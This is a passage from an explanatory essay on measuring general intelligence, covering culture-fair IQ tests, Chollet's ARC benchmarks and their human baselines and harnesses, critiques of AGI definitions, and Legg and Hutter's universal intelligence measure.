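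Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of the objection. They note that skill at puzzles like Raven's matrices strongly predicts other abilities in people but may not in AI, so they give reasoning the same ten points as everything else and don't treat it as a sign of overall intelligence. Burnell and colleagues could likewise say that they use a battery only as a checklist of what a system can do. On this view, if a system repeats a phone number correctly after two days, it can remember a phone number for two days, and researchers don't need a study of human populations to confirm it.

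This is a good defence of tasks that matter for their own sake, such as remembering what a user said, transcribing speech or planning a journey. It doesn't justify tasks that psychologists chose only as signs of something else, such as naming the colour of ink or sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing, which hardly anyone needs to do. The defence also doesn't show that the checklist is the right one, and LeCun and his colleagues would reject it because they deny that human abilities are general.

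Psychologists settle questions like these by checking what a score predicts, and AI researchers could do the same. They could grade a group of systems on both batteries, then give each system several months of work that neither battery includes, such as running the two towns' water office. If the scores for long-term storage predicted which systems did well and the reaction times didn't, the examiner could drop the reaction times. Burnell and colleagues agree that the links between their faculties and real-world performance still need evidence of this kind. The systems would need to have very different designs, because among LLMs trained on much the same text, almost any score might predict any other.

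## Can a test leave human culture out?

The alien loses marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery for not knowing "White Christmas". An examiner could swap in a song from the alien's planet or use only questions that favour no culture. In the 1930s, psychologists began trying to write such questions for people. Since 2019, François Chollet has been trying to do much the same to compare people with machines.

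### Shapes instead of words

John Raven published his Progressive Matrices in 1938. A typical puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. For example, every row might contain a circle, a square and a triangle, while the number of dots beside them increases from one column to the next. The test-taker works out both rules and picks the missing figure from a set of options. Raymond Cattell, who separated fluid from crystallised ability, published a "culture-free" test in 1940. It included matrices and tasks such as placing a dot inside one shape but outside another. He later called the test "culture-fair", which is a weaker claim, because a test can be fair to two cultures if both prepare people for it equally well.

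Apart from the instructions, these tests use no words, and the shapes are simple enough for anyone with normal sight to see. Many researchers therefore assumed that a difference in scores reflected a difference in reasoning ability. Some compared the average scores of ethnic groups and attributed the differences to genes.

Scores have risen too quickly for that assumption to be safe. In 1987 James Flynn reported that young Dutch men had gained about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982 on the Dutch army's version of Raven's matrices. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from 31 countries over about a century. They estimated that scores had risen by 4.1 points per decade on tests of fluid reasoning, which were supposed to depend least on culture, but by only 2.1 on tests of acquired knowledge. At 4.1 points per decade, an average person from a century ago would score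 about 59 by today's standards. Psychologists associate scores in that range with intellectual disability, but nobody believes that half the population was intellectually disabled a century ago.

Genes can't change that much in thirty years. Better nutrition and health may explain some of the rise, and they wouldn't make the tests unfair to any culture. But schooling has also expanded greatly, and Judd and colleagues found that it improves both knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Flynn thought that modern life trains people to sort things into abstract categories, which is much of what a matrix puzzle requires.

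### What a matrix puzzle assumes

Gonthier (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing*, identified nine sources of cultural difference that could affect performance on tests like Raven's. The table gives some of his examples.

| What the solver has to do | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Look at the figures in the intended order | Readers of Hebrew and Arabic tend to scan pictures from right to left |
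| Recognise and remember shapes | The Himba language of Namibia had no words for circles, squares or triangles, and people without such words found regular shapes no easier to learn than irregular ones |
| Sort colours as the designer did | Speakers of Berinmo in Papua New Guinea, which has five colour words, remembered colours by those five categories |
| Notice how many things there are | Speakers of Pirahã in the Amazon, which has few number words or none, did very badly at matching quantities of objects |
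| Treat a shape and its mirror image as different | Speakers of some Mayan and Tamil languages treated them as the same, even after instructions not to |
| Notice what is to the left of what | Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr in Australia would say that a square is north of a triangle, so their description of a puzzle changes if someone turns the page |

The grid is also a convention. Patricia Greenfield, whom Gonthier quotes, calls matrices "a conventionalized cultural genre", and people who use spreadsheets and read comics get a lot of practice with rows and columns. A vocabulary test can be translated into another language, but nobody adapts the grid for people who lack that practice. This may be why several groups in Gonthier's review did adequately on verbal tests but very badly on tests with abstract figures.

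The most informative results come from studies in which people used different materials or practiced the test. Robert Serpell found that Zambian children, who often make models out of wire, were much better at copying shapes in wire than at drawing them. They also did better with wire than English children did. In Ghana, Gustav Jahoda's teenage participants scored fairly close to an English sample on Raven's matrices, but only after considerable practice with the test. If poor spatial reasoning had caused the low scores, new materials or practice should have made much less difference.

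Many of these studies are small and decades old, and Gonthier deliberately focused on groups with little exposure to Western pictures. He doesn't estimate how many points each difference lowers a score by. The studies are good evidence that someone can reason well and still get a low score, which is enough to reject the idea that the tests are free of culture. However, we can learn much less from them about two people who went to the same school.

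### Chollet's definition

Chollet wanted a test on which a machine couldn't do well just because its developers had given it a lot of knowledge or practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he therefore defined intelligence in terms of learning, as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in *On a measure of intelligence*, 2024). The definition takes into account what the learner already knows, how much experience it gets, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

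Suppose two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 hours and the other after 1,000. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first has probably shown more intelligence. We'd change our minds if we learned that she had played a similar game for years. To compare two learners, an examiner has to account for both their experience and their priors, meaning the knowledge they started with.

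Listing everything an adult knows would be hopeless, so Chollet designed puzzles that need very little of that knowledge. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, assumes only core knowledge. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) summarises the account of Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, who proposed four core systems, for objects, actions, numbers and space, and considered a fifth for social understanding. The puzzles draw on objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, and don't require language or facts about the world.

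This removes Shakespeare but leaves many human assumptions. If a blue square disappears behind a red bar and reappears on the other side, the solver is supposed to assume it's the same square. The alien designs bridges, so it presumably thinks in terms of solid, lasting objects and would probably do well. A mind that had evolved as a pattern of currents in a gas might have no reason to divide the world into such objects. It would have to discover objects before it could discover the rule, and it would get a low score even if it learned faster than any person. Chollet accepts this limit. In a passage that Melanie Mitchell quotes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, he says ARC measures "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence".

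LLMs have a mild version of the same problem, because they usually receive a grid as rows of digits. In a grid 64 cells wide, vertically adjacent cells are 64 places apart in the text, so a vertical line doesn't look like a line. Even a solver that sees the picture needs some judgement. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) notes that recognising an object in these puzzles can depend on context. For example, two touching blue squares might be two objects in one puzzle and a single rectangle in another.

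### Is core knowledge innate?

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on the annual ARC competition, says that children typically acquire core knowledge before age four and that this knowledge is "universally shared by all humans". The further claim that it is innate is controversial, according to Mitchell.

The best-known argument is about objects. Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman placed a box behind a screen in front of five-month-olds. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to swing back through the space where the box was, as if this surprised them. Perhaps younger babies know the toy is there but forget about it or can't coordinate a search. Critics reply that babies may look longer at a movement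 for other reasons. Babies this age have also had five months to watch how things behave.

Who is right hardly matters for comparing people, as long as all children end up with the same knowledge. Gonthier's review gives reasons to doubt that they do, at least for counting and mirror images. But people can share a basic sense of quantity or symmetry and still differ in how much attention they pay to it.

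The answer matters more when people are compared with machines. If evolution gives people the notion of an object, it is one of their priors, and an engineer could fairly build it into a machine. If children learn it by watching the world for several years, it is part of their experience, and a machine could just as fairly watch several years of video before the test. Chollet's definition works in both cases, but the examiner needs to know what each learner started with.

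### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for AI systems for longer than most benchmarks do. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best competition entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. At the end of that year, a preliminary version of OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5% of a similar set, at a cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle, according to Mitchell.

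In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2. It uses the same kind of grids, but the rules have more steps and interact with one another. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second.

The foundation came to suspect that developers had trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. A computer can check answers automatically, so a model can make up puzzles, solve them, and train on its correct solutions, millions of times over. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model only digits and didn't mention ARC or the color code that ARC researchers use. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches that code. This is strong evidence that ARC material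 was in the training data, though it doesn't show how much the material raised the score. The test was designed to exclude cultural knowledge, but the model had learned a convention shared by the people who work on it.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out what the goal is, and then plan how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

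The designers were stricter about culture this time. They banned letters, written numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Their list of priors no longer includes counting, but it does include gravity, momentum, bouncing and the idea that some objects have goals. They published only 25 of the games and made the hidden ones harder and different in kind, so practice on the public games should help less.

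Even so, the format assumes some cultural knowledge. People and models receive the same English introduction, which begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Somebody who has played video games expects levels to get harder, looks for something to control, and takes a shrinking bar at the edge of the screen as a bad sign. Greenfield's description of matrices as a cultural genre fits video games at least as well.

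### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of its tasks. It doesn't mean that a typical person gets everything right.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives human scores of 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1, but from only two people. In a larger study, people recruited online averaged 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on the harder public evaluation puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. For 99% of the evaluation puzzles, at least one of the ten people assigned to the puzzle solved it. More than 400 people took part in tests of ARC-AGI-2 and scored about 60% on average. The foundation kept a puzzle if at least two of them had solved it.

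The foundation studied people most carefully for ARC-AGI-3. It tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, without telling them that the study was about AI. Each person played for 90 minutes and received at least $115, plus $5 for every game completed. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished every level on their first attempt. That rule isn't very demanding, because a game that only one person in five could finish would still pass about 62% of the time with ten players.

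ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each of the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. Across all 25, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The hidden games are harder for both people and machines, so people probably finish them less often.

The score also depends on how many actions a player takes. On each level, the examiner compares the player's count, a, with a human baseline, h, and awards

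(h / a)²

up to a limit slightly above full marks. If the baseline is 20 actions, a player who takes 28 gets 51% for the level, one who takes 40 gets 25%, and one who takes 200 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so on a level that half the group never finished, it describes the better players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that an average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

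A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore well above what a typical person achieves. The human baseline also comes from people in one American city. To find out how much culture remains in the games, the foundation could give them to people who have never played a video game and see whether the baseline changes.

### Scores from 2025 to 2026

Machines improved much faster than the designers expected. The table gives results in order for each test.

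| Test | Date | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 95.0 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
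| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9 |

The 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own table of results, while ARC Prize itself ran the ARC-AGI-3 tests, using hidden games. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) still reported both scores at the end of October. Newer models have appeared since September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a general index of AI performance. Astra may therefore not hold the record for long.

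In the run that scored 98.6%, Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize acknowledges in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its designers had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines once machines could finish the games.

### What the model remembers between moves

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model each new picture, passes the model's move back to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see. Astra played the same hidden games with both harnesses, and most of the difference between its two scores comes from how much of the earlier play it could see.

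OpenAI investigated the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. The model reasons privately at some length before each move. The harness discarded this reasoning after every move, so the model had a record of its actions and a few brief notes, but not the plan behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. A picture has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 pictures. Some levels take about 50 actions, so the start of a level could be deleted before the model finished it.

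When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized earlier play instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also produced only about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn. The provider's harness that ARC Prize used for Astra in September also keeps the reasoning and summarizes earlier play. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in this harness with its reasoning setting switched off, far more than it scored in the standard harness at the highest setting. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the two models played in different harnesses.

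ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare companies' models under identical conditions. The model can carry forward any notes it writes, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win on those terms. The harness is reasonable for comparing models with each other, but poor for comparing a model with a person. The people in San Francisco had no notebook, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. If a person had to forget her reasoning after every move and rely on a few notes, we wouldn't treat a low score as a measure of how well she learns.

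The opposite mistake is also possible, because people can build much of their own intelligence into a harness. Researchers at Duke University wrote one after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The team behind Strands Agents, Amazon Web Services' open-source toolkit for building AI agents, says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. That would mean little if the score came from the public games, because the foundation has released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying people's moves.

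It seems fair to allow a memory system if its designers built it for general use and it works on games they have never seen. By that standard, Astra's 99.9% is the better measure of what the system can learn, and its 62.7% shows how much it depends on one kind of memory. Some doubt remains, because ARC Prize can't inspect the reasoning that OpenAI's software preserves, and OpenAI had been studying the public games for at least a month before Astra's release. By the same standard, an examiner should let the alien use its own memory, even if it keeps everything, and should switch off only what somebody has added for the test.

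Some of the very low early scores were therefore partly, but not entirely, a result of the harness. Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for an average person after the change, and the Duke harness didn't help Opus 4.6 at all on the game that harness hadn't been built for.

### What a high score shows

Astra played hidden games that the designers had made different from the public ones, and it learned most of them in fewer actions than people did. It can't have done this by remembering the answers, unless the hidden games had leaked. This is good evidence that Astra can work out the rules of a small unfamiliar world from a few observations, an ability sceptics often said LLMs lacked.

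Astra used ideas from human culture to play the games, so its play isn't evidence that a system can become intelligent without that culture. It kept notes in a shorthand it invented, recording the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying, and the direction it faced ("facing west"). In a separate trial that allowed it to write programs, it wrote one to solve mazes and another to predict where guards would walk. People invented coordinates, compass directions and search algorithms, and Astra learned them from human text. The games contain no cultural references, but a player can still use cultural tools to solve them, just as a person can use algebra on a problem about falling stones.

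Chollet's definition is supposed to account for what a learner brings to a task, but the score counts only the actions a player takes inside the game. It leaves out everything Astra had read beforehand and the reasoning it does between moves. The designers tried to deal with prior knowledge by choosing games where it wouldn't help much, but that is hard to guarantee for a system that has read about thousands of games. It is also hard to say how much experience a person in San Francisco brings, so nobody can yet work out whether Astra or the person learns more efficiently in Chollet's full sense.

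ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules, a definite way to win and a narrow format. A high score, like AlphaZero's success at chess, doesn't show whether the system could handle a problem as loosely defined as the water dispute.

The test does show that she can recognise an important part of general intelligence without asking about anybody's history or jokes. For six months it separated weak systems from strong ones using only coloured cells. Finding out whether that part of intelligence depends on culture would require testing a system that had never learned from human text. One such system, a small image-processing network that learned which actions would change the picture, came first in a preview competition in 2025. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by trying as many actions as it could. If a network like that learned the games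 in as few moves as a person does, that would be much better evidence than Astra's 99.9% that this kind of learning doesn't need human culture.

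## Can generality be measured without humans as the standard?

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many moves people needed, and the designers kept only games that at least two people had finished. Most tests of general intelligence similarly use people as a standard. Goldfeder and colleagues, whose team includes Yann LeCun, think this approach rests on a mistake about what "general" means. Other researchers have tried to define a measure of intelligence without reference to people.

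### Carlsen's chess

People commonly call human intelligence general for two reasons. An ordinary educated person can plan, move around, reason abstractly and understand what she sees. People can also specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues call both reasons circular, because "general" in each means covering the range of things people do, which makes people general by definition.

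Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is chess. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player of all time, yet he would lose to a program that isn't hard to write today. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, and that humans as a species are bad at it. In their view, evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, and we think our abilities are general because we can't see what we are missing.

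The example shows that people are far from the best possible chess players, but generality is the range of tasks someone can do, not their skill at one of them. Evolution didn't prepare people for chess, but millions have learned to play it, and some of them wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. This is evidence that human abilities are fairly broad.

Chess shows that a standard needn't involve people. With perfect play, every position is a win, a loss or a draw, so in principle an examiner could grade a player by how often her moves throw away a win or a draw. Breadth has no similar standard, because to count the tasks a system can do, the examiner has to decide what counts as one task and which tasks matter.

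Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They think none of the well-known definitions meets all three requirements.

| Definition | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Matching the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Inconsistent, because human cognition isn't general |
| Learning new skills efficiently (Chollet) | Inconsistent, because Chollet admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
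| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not possible to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

The charge of inconsistency assumes that "general" means "without limits", but people don't normally use the word that way. They call a hospital general because it treats many conditions, even though it sends some patients elsewhere. A better objection to the human-centred definitions is that they are arbitrary. They cover one range of tasks out of many, and that choice needs a justification.

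### No free lunch

The objection to Legg and Hutter's definition is based partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem also supports LeCun's case for world models.

No method beats the others on average when every possible problem counts equally. Suppose, for example, that a learner sees the first two symbols of a three-symbol string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. There are eight possible strings. A learner that always repeats the second symbol is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111. A learner that always switches is right for the other four, and one that always answers 0 is also right for four. Every rule gets four out of eight, because each beginning has two possible endings and the rule can match only one of them.

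Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each, so a system that concentrated on a few tasks would beat it at those. Their example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built solely to predict the shapes of proteins. They would not expect an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to match a specialist at either task.

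The argument about energy assumes that each task needs its own share, but one method often works for many tasks. A child who has learned to add can do infinitely many sums. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, but note that it can hurt when the tasks make conflicting demands on the same network. They are probably right that a specialist will usually beat a generalist with the same resources at the specialist's own task. That is a good reason to build specialists, but it doesn't show that a broadly competent system is impossible.

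The theorem has less force than it seems to, because the world doesn't present every possible problem equally often. Most long strings of 0s and 1s have no pattern, but the world has regular patterns, such as day following night. A learner that expects simple patterns, whether a person or the alien, can therefore do better than other learners on nearly everything it meets.

### A replacement for AGI

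Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They define this as intelligence that is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. This is close to Chollet's definition, as they acknowledge, but they refuse to call it general and don't want to tie progress to human scores. They also think testing skills one at a time is hopeless because there are endlessly many.

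This definition still depends on humans in two ways. It requires the system to beat people at everything people do, so human abilities determine both the range of tasks and the minimum standard. It also counts tasks outside that range only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possibilities, and both depend on what people want.

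They say their argument doesn't depend on the definition of utility, but an examiner would have to choose one. If the alien learned a new branch of mathematics in an hour but took a year to learn how to plan a wedding, its average learning speed would depend on how many of the test's tasks resembled each.

### Hassabis and Musk reply

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues report that Hassabis thinks the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer Turing described in 1936. On this view, the brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

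Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people have neither kind of intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, which nobody can do. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Hassabis's standard seems too easy to meet. A pocket computer could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Kenny Easwaran, a commenter at Daily Nous, notes that a universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine but usually runs much more slowly than the original. If acting intelligently includes acting in time, he argues, the imitation may be much less intelligent.

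Handling most possible problems is too hard a standard for generality. For example, there are 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, possible black-and-white pictures of 8 by 8 cells, and a rule that sorts them into two groups has to place every one. Most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to store one is to list all 2^64 decisions, which takes about 2.3 million terabytes. Neither people nor any machine of ordinary size could learn such a rule, and nobody would have a use for it. Our failure to handle most possible problems therefore doesn't show that we are specialised compared with anything that could exist.

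In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) takes a position between these two, arguing that a claim of generality has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. "Human-level" doesn't specify these, because people differ in culture, education and tools. "Able to solve any problem" doesn't either, because some problems can't be solved by any program, such as deciding for any given program whether it will ever stop. If we exclude those problems, the content of the claim depends on how we describe the ones that remain.

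He also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop counting as AGI. Suppose the pass mark is success on 95% of tasks, and a system gets exactly 95%. If the examiner replaces one task in a hundred with a task the system can't do, its success rate could fall to 94%, but no lower. The system would then lose the label even though its score had barely changed, which is a reason to report scores rather than labels.

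Hassabis defines the tasks an AGI must do by reference to people. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) transcribes and largely endorses a January 2026 interview in which he required all the cognitive abilities that humans have, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics or a new kind of art, as well as control of a body. Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years* reports that in February he suggested training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it came up with general relativity. In October, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) described a version in which the training data stops at 1901 and the model has to make Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

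No individual could pass all of this, so the standard is what the whole species has achieved. That differs from the generality of a Turing machine, which Hassabis defended against LeCun, though it may be a reasonable target for engineers. An alien that had discovered relativity by itself but had never made any art would not meet Hassabis's definition.

### Story's objection

Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, found a similar tension in Chen and colleagues' argument. They define AGI by the cognitive tasks a human can do. Critics say AGI needs a body, partly because some human tasks involve movement, but Chen and colleagues dismiss this demand as anthropocentric. Story points out that their own definition is anthropocentric. He says their disembodied alien may well be intelligent, but it can't control a body, so it lacks some core human abilities and doesn't have AGI as they define it.

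Chen and colleagues could reply that they take the range of tasks from people without requiring a system to do them in a human way. This answers a critic who demands a human body for its own sake, but not one who asks whether the system can tie a shoelace, which is a task people do. They would have to say that tying a shoelace isn't cognitive, or that it is one of the few exceptions "almost all" allows. Either answer may be right, but neither follows from a definition that only refers to human tasks.

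The same problem arises for culture. Explaining a joke is a cognitive task that most people can do, so anyone who uses this definition needs a reason not to require it.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

A definition that doesn't mention people would avoid these difficulties. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and called it "in no way anthropocentric". They first defined intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then defined each part mathematically.

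An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if she is right. With fair coins, she should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good learner will eventually notice and change her guess. The agent learns how well it is doing from the reward, so nobody has to explain the goal in words, and a dog or the alien could play.

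The measure adds up an agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, where the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

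The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. We consider 10 the intelligent answer because its rule is simpler. An agent that expects simple rules will be right more often under this weighting.

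The weights also keep the "no free lunch" theorem from applying, because it assumes that every problem counts equally. Infinitely many environments couldn't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite.

The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment. The score depends on how well an agent performs, not how it works, so Legg and Hutter would give a high score even to an enormous look-up table like Block's if it performed well.

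They didn't know how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, so they thought people might not score much higher than some learning programs.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose there are only three environments, each with a left button and a right button. In the first, the left button always gives a reward. In the second, a button gives a reward only if it isn't the one the agent pressed last. In the third, the rewarded button follows a longer pattern. Agent A is good at the first environment and bad at the others, while agent B is mediocre at the first and good at the others.

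| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Program length in language 1 | Program length in language 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left always pays | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Switching pays | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| Longer pattern | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 |

In language 1, the weights are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32. The scores are:

A: 0.9/2 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.481

B: 0.5/2 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.391

Language 2 has a very short command for "switch", so the first two weights change places:

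A: 0.9/8 + 0.2/2 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.219

B: 0.5/8 + 0.9/2 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.541

A is more intelligent in language 1, and B is more intelligent in language 2. Neither agent has changed.

Mathematicians have partly answered this by showing that a translator always lets one language run programs from another, so the shortest programs for the same task in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of the translator. But a difference of c bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^c. Two bits were enough to reverse the ranking in the example, and a translator between two real languages may take thousands. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges the problem but predicts that the choice among simple languages will make little difference for highly intelligent machines.

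In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how serious the problem can be. They proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some language gives that behaviour almost the highest possible score. They constructed a language in which one environment has nearly all the weight. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to the chosen behaviour, but gives no more reward once the agent does anything else. Another such language gives almost the lowest possible score to AIXI, the theoretical agent that would score highest in the original language.

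Leike and Hutter agree that such a rigged language is unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator doesn't solve the problem because, according to their results, a language can bring the chosen behaviour within 0.001 of the top score even though ordinary programs need only about ten extra bits to run in it. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify the natural languages by how easily each one can simulate the others, but he proved that his method gives no stable answer.

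In practice, an examiner would probably choose a language whose basic commands seem natural to her, such as counting, repeating and comparing. These commands are much less specific to humans than a question about "White Christmas", and the alien might well choose the same ones. But a mind that had evolved as currents in a gas might find other operations basic, and there is no mathematical reason to think its language would be worse.

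A second problem is that simple environments dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on how it performs in the ones below 100 bits. A hundred bits is about twelve letters of ordinary computer text. That is too little to describe the water dispute between the two towns, so an agent could be useless at settling it and lose almost no points. An examiner could give more weight to complex problems that matter to people, but she would then be using a human standard again.

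Some researchers would reject any such total, whatever the weights. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) call them pluralists in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Realists think intelligence is one capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree, while pluralists think there are many kinds that can't be compared on a single scale. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have walked. This works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Pluralists think it makes no sense to ask which method is more intelligent overall. But Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligence, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

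### From a definition to a test

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, even after choosing a language, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. A practical test has to replace K with something computable and use a sample of environments.

José Hernández-Orallo had already built a test on related ideas in the late 1990s. His C-test asks people to complete sequences of letters, and a formula gives the complexity of each one. The formula counts running time as well as program length, which makes it computable. *Universal Intelligence* gives some examples:

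| Sequence | Answer | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j, _ | m | 9 |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _ | g | 12 |
| c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, _ | d | 14 |

In the second sequence, one series goes forward through the alphabet two letters at a time (a, c, e, g), and another goes backward from a to z, y and x. Hernández-Orallo used a sequence only if every alternative answer required a much more complex rule, which also made the choice of language less important. *Universal Intelligence* reports that people's results were intuitively reasonable. It mainly criticizes the C-test for testing only prediction, whereas an intelligent agent also has to act. The solver also needs to know the order of the alphabet, so an examiner would have to teach that to the alien first.

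Tests of this kind may also be too narrow, as IQ tests are for machines. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe published a program that could answer common types of IQ question.

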